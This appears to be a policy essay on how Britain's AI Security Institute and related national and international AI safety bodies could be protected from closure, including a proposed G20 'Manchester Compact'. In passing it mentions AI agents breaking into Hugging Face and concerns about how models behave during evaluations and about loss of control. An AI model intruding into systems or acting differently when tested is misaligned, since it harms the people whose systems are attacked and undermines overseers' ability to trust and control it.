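A recurring legal duty makes neglect visible. Since 2011, for example, the law has required Britain's official economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, to produce at least two forecasts a year. When Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast, investors and MPs noticed at once, and the omission became part of the case against the plan. Parliament later gave the forecaster the right to publish its own assessment if a government does this again. If AISI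 had to report to Parliament every year on what frontier models can do, a minister who wanted to ignore the subject would have to explain why there was no report.

A law could also require developers to report incidents to AISI. That would give AISI work whoever was prime minister, and closing it would leave no body to receive the reports.

Users can help protect an institute from closure only if they would notice the loss quickly and know whom to complain to. The public is poorly placed to do either, since people don't see the attacks that testing prevents. The National Cyber Security Centre is better placed because it uses AISI's cyber findings. Outside evaluators use AISI's free testing software, but they could keep running it for some time after AISI closed, so they value AISI more than they depend on it. Developers learn about their models' weaknesses from the institutes at little cost.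 OpenAI has even lobbied for the American institute, though a company might be less supportive just after an embarrassing result.

A government has reason not to close a body whose staff are hard to replace, because it could not rebuild the team quickly if it changed its mind. But those staff can leave even if the body stays open, and AI companies are always hiring. This protection therefore depends on pay and on the work staying interesting.

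Support from more than one party matters most at elections. AISI has survived one election and then a change of prime minister within the governing party. The American institute has supporters in both parties in Congress, but they have not yet raised its budget, because it is easier to praise a body than to put it ahead of other claims on funds.

Partners abroad make closing one of these bodies more diplomatically damaging, and can take over some of its work afterwards. But they offer little protection against a government that is determined to act. The White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI even though the institute belonged to the Network.

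### How the bodies compare

Two of these features need broader definitions for the international bodies. "More than one party" means support from rival powers, above all the United States and China, and "partners abroad" means members that could carry on if the main sponsor left.

| Feature | AISI | American institute | Summit series | Network | Scientific report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
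| Statutory footing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Money fixed for several years | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Recurring legal duty | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Users who would object | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Staff who are hard to replace | Present | Partial | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial |
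| Backing from more than one party | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Partners abroad | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Present |

Some of these marks are debatable. The UN panel gets "partial" for its legal footing because a General Assembly resolution gives it a three-year mandate and calls for annual reports, but such a resolution is weaker than a statute and this mandate expires. The mandate also doesn't guarantee three years of funding, so the panel's mark for money is the least certain in the table. The scientific report gets "partial" for money on the assumption that Britain pays for it out of AISI's settlement. Its mark for staff mostly reflects how hard Yoshua Bengio would be to replace.

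Adding up the marks would be misleading because the bodies need different things. The summit series needs only one government at a time that is willing to host, and each host gets a few days of prestige in return. A testing institute needs steadier support than that. The American institute has almost as little protection as the summits and much greater needs, so it looks the most exposed of the six.

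The Network and the report also depend on AISI, which coordinates the Network and houses most of the report's secretariat. AISI has no legal protection, which leaves them exposed too. One act of Parliament could strengthen all three if it listed these jobs among AISI's duties.

### What protection costs

Closeness to a head of government can bring immediate results, but it is a weak substitute for legal protection. AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on a Sunday, and he quoted them to MPs the next day. But he decided how to use the letter, and advisers who depend on one person's interest have a reason to keep that person interested. The danger is greater in Washington, because the American institute's officials report informally to a White House that also negotiates with the companies whose models they test.

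The Office for Budget Responsibility may offer a model for reducing this drawback. It works closely with the Treasury and sees its plans in confidence, but the law gives it complete discretion over its judgements and requires it to publish them. AISI could advise the prime minister privately and still have a duty to publish its main findings on a fixed date. It would have to withhold anything that might help an attacker, and ministers would be tempted to stretch that exception.

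A security mandate gives an institute powerful allies and a purpose that politicians of any party find hard to oppose. When the Prime Minister's Office summarised the October Budget, it put frontier testing in a £500 million package with AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A chancellor looking for savings would find it awkward to cut that package. But AISI had had "Security" in its name for months when ministers froze its future budget in 2025, so the label seems to protect existing money better than it attracts more.

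But the work then tends to narrow toward what security agencies care about. AISI stopped working on bias, and the American institute concentrates on "demonstrable risks". More results may also become secret. Chinese testers would probably find it harder to deal with an institute that works with a defence laboratory, which matters if an agreement on frontier AI ever needs evaluators whom both sides trust.

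Law changes more slowly than AI. If Parliament had passed an act in November 2023 that defined AISI's job in the terms used at the Bletchley Park summit, it would probably have required the institute to test models before their release. By 2026 some of the most serious worries were about what models do before release, during evaluations or inside the companies that use them to build their successors. An institute with a narrow legal duty might have kept to testing finished products. The American bill has a smaller version of this problem because its cap on top technical experts would be much harder to lift once it was law.

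Drafters can avoid some of this by writing into the statute only what should not change, such as the institute's existence, its right of access and its duty to publish. They could leave the choice of tests to a plan that the institute revises every year. But loose wording gives an unsympathetic minister room to redirect the work. The American commerce secretary rewrote his institute's tasks without a vote in Congress, and a vague statute would allow much the same.

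### Can the Manchester Compact turn attention into obligation?

Burnham is trying to use the current attention to get commitments from other governments. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He has proposed four guardrails, and governments could turn each one into a real duty if they were willing.

| Guardrail | Duty it could become | Main obstacle |
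|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Developers must show that they can detect failures and stop a model, including before release | No known method guarantees a model's behaviour |
| Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly | A deadline for reports and an office to receive them | Companies may fear lawsuits and losing secrets to rivals |
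| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | A right of access for evaluators whom the company did not choose | American companies may need Washington's consent |
| The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Limits on who may use dangerous abilities | Anyone can download an open-weight model |

Incident reporting is the easiest to enforce, because an official can check whether a report arrived on time. The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest, because current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to AISI's letter to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times. The second half of that guardrail, on noticing failures and stepping in, is more realistic.

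Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who used the position to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis by Politico, makes the comparison and says that Britain will start by seeking consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. This makes sense because testers can agree on how to measure a danger before their governments agree on what to do about it. But Brown was responding to losses every member had already suffered. He could also hand the work to regulators with legal powers, which most of the AI institutes lack. When Burnham announced the compact, he did not say who would check whether governments kept to it.

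The compact would do more to preserve the institutes if it gave one of them a recurring task. The members could ask the Network to report to every G20 summit on how developers are meeting the standards, or ask the OECD to add the guardrails to the questionnaire it already runs for the G7. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. If they accept, AISI will gain users who would notice its absence, but its already busy staff will have to serve them.

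The G20's recent position is quite different from Burnham's. Its innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, hosted by the American government. In their joint statement, they said that each country should write its own rules and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though they left room for talks between governments. They did not mention frontier models or human control. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the statement has six pillars, including innovation, skills, intellectual property and supply chains. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press, in *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*, described the statement as a call to refrain from rules that would hinder companies' innovation.

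At the same meeting, the ministers issued *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which repeats the sovereignty sentence. They want governments to apply existing laws where possible, write new rules only for "novel considerations" that those laws cannot handle, and weigh what would be lost by delaying a technology. They also want international cooperation to be voluntary. As a G20 member, Britain joined this consensus only weeks before its prime minister asked the UN for global standards.

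The Chapel Hill texts do leave Burnham some openings. AI that builds its own successors is a novel consideration by any reasonable reading. The ministers also agreed to revise rules when new capabilities or evidence show that the old ones no longer fit, and they encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", which nearly describes the Network's work. A British negotiator could present testing standards as a continuation of Chapel Hill, but would find it much harder to present binding limits that way.

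Burnham told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". Hours earlier, Trump had said there that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the United States and China on board.

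That condition is especially hard to meet because the United States and China object to different things. The United States resists global rules in any forum. China says it wants international standards but would rather set them mainly through the UN, which its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, backed for that role at Chapel Hill, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Jiang also described openness and open source as part of AI's nature, which is hard to reconcile with a guardrail about keeping AI away from bad actors. Moving the compact to the UN might please China but would not win over the United States, which voted against the UN's scientific panel.

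Burnham could settle for a group of willing countries. They could agree on a stronger text, but most of the leading developers would answer to governments outside the group. The Paris Call already has this weakness, and a second agreement like it would add little unless its signers were prepared to make compliance a condition of access to their markets.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction grow too serious. The paper came out in March, before agents broke into Hugging Face and hackers disrupted Britain's pensions department. Those events changed the mood in London, but the American government still rejects international controls, so they were evidently not the kind of crisis that breaks the deadlock. The paper's longest chapter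 is about preparing for such a crisis. On that view, a compact that fails in 2027 could still be useful as a finished draft when a crisis comes, provided someone keeps it up to date.

G20 leaders had not met by 5 December but are due to meet in Miami later that month, after which Burnham takes over. AISI is due to publish details of the proposed standards before the meeting, and the leaders' response will be the first sign of whether the Americans will discuss them at all. Burnham also faces obstacles at home. Enikos mentions disagreements inside his government and a tight timetable, and says Burnham admits he first needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister. Some of his more technically minded colleagues scoffed in WhatsApp groups at his surprise over how important AI had become.

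The compact may even delay the protection that AISI lacks. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible for rules on developers, since a company could respond to strict British rules by launching elsewhere. The case for waiting is much weaker for the institute itself, because Parliament could put AISI on a statutory footing and require annual reports without giving any developer a reason to leave, whatever Washington or Beijing did.

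### The case against keeping the bodies as they are

Many people would not regret losing these institutions in their present form, and some of their reasons are good. The critics who thought the Bletchley Park summit neglected present harms have, if anything, a stronger case now, because AISI's security mandate has moved it further from discrimination and civil rights, though it does study some current crimes. If AISI depends on its security partners to survive, protecting it also means protecting its focus on security.

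Other public bodies rarely have AISI's skills or access, so the argument that they can deal with bias is only partly convincing. AISI could run more tests for discrimination or manipulation on the models it already receives, but it would need more staff to do so without neglecting its other work. Closing it would not give the critics what they want, because the government would not necessarily spend the savings on their concerns.

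Not everyone accepts that governments have to choose. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), three AI governance groups urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI). They listed loss of control alongside large-scale manipulation, including of children, and systematic human rights violations. Given the fears voters report in polls, a remit that broad might win an institute more public support than one limited to weapons and cyberattacks.

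Another group of critics thinks that the alarm of 2023 sent policy in the wrong direction from the start. They argue that governments reacted to predictions from people who were selling AI, and taught the public to fear a technology that could improve medicine and raise living standards. The G20 ministers' point about the harm from delay is a respectable version of this argument. Delaying a useful product by two years also does harm, but that harm gets less political attention.

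But this is not a good argument against the institutes. AISI has never had the power to delay a release, so society has given up little for it beyond its budget and the other work its researchers might have done. The evidence of danger is also much stronger than it was in 2023. The sceptics' criticism of the institutes' design is stronger, because the founders planned mainly to inspect finished models.

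The remaining critics want something much stronger. Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to a joint statement by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). People who share that view worry that a well-liked institute without powers makes it easier for a government to avoid passing a law, because a minister can point to the experts instead. They have some grounds for this, since Narayan offered both expert institutions and legislation in his October speech but announced no bill. In 2023 Chatham House called the Bletchley Park summit and the new institute potentially "important first steps", but three years later it is unclear when Britain will take the next one.

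A similar worry applies to the international bodies. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn of fragmentation, in which regimes led by the G7 and by China split the world's standards, and of "hollowness", which they connect with new mechanisms such as the UN's scientific panel. Legal protection would not cure hollowness, and could make it worse by preserving a body that governments had stopped listening to.

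But a treaty or a regulator would need much of what the institutes have built. A regulator without testers would depend on companies' descriptions of their own models. Countries that agreed to limit self-improvement would need to know how much of a company's research its models were doing. In November, AISI's directors still had to quote the companies' own figures for this. An abrupt closure would scatter the people best placed to work out a better method. If Parliament instead created a regulator and moved AISI's testers into it, the institute would no longer exist as a separate body, but most of those who want to preserve it would have little reason to object.
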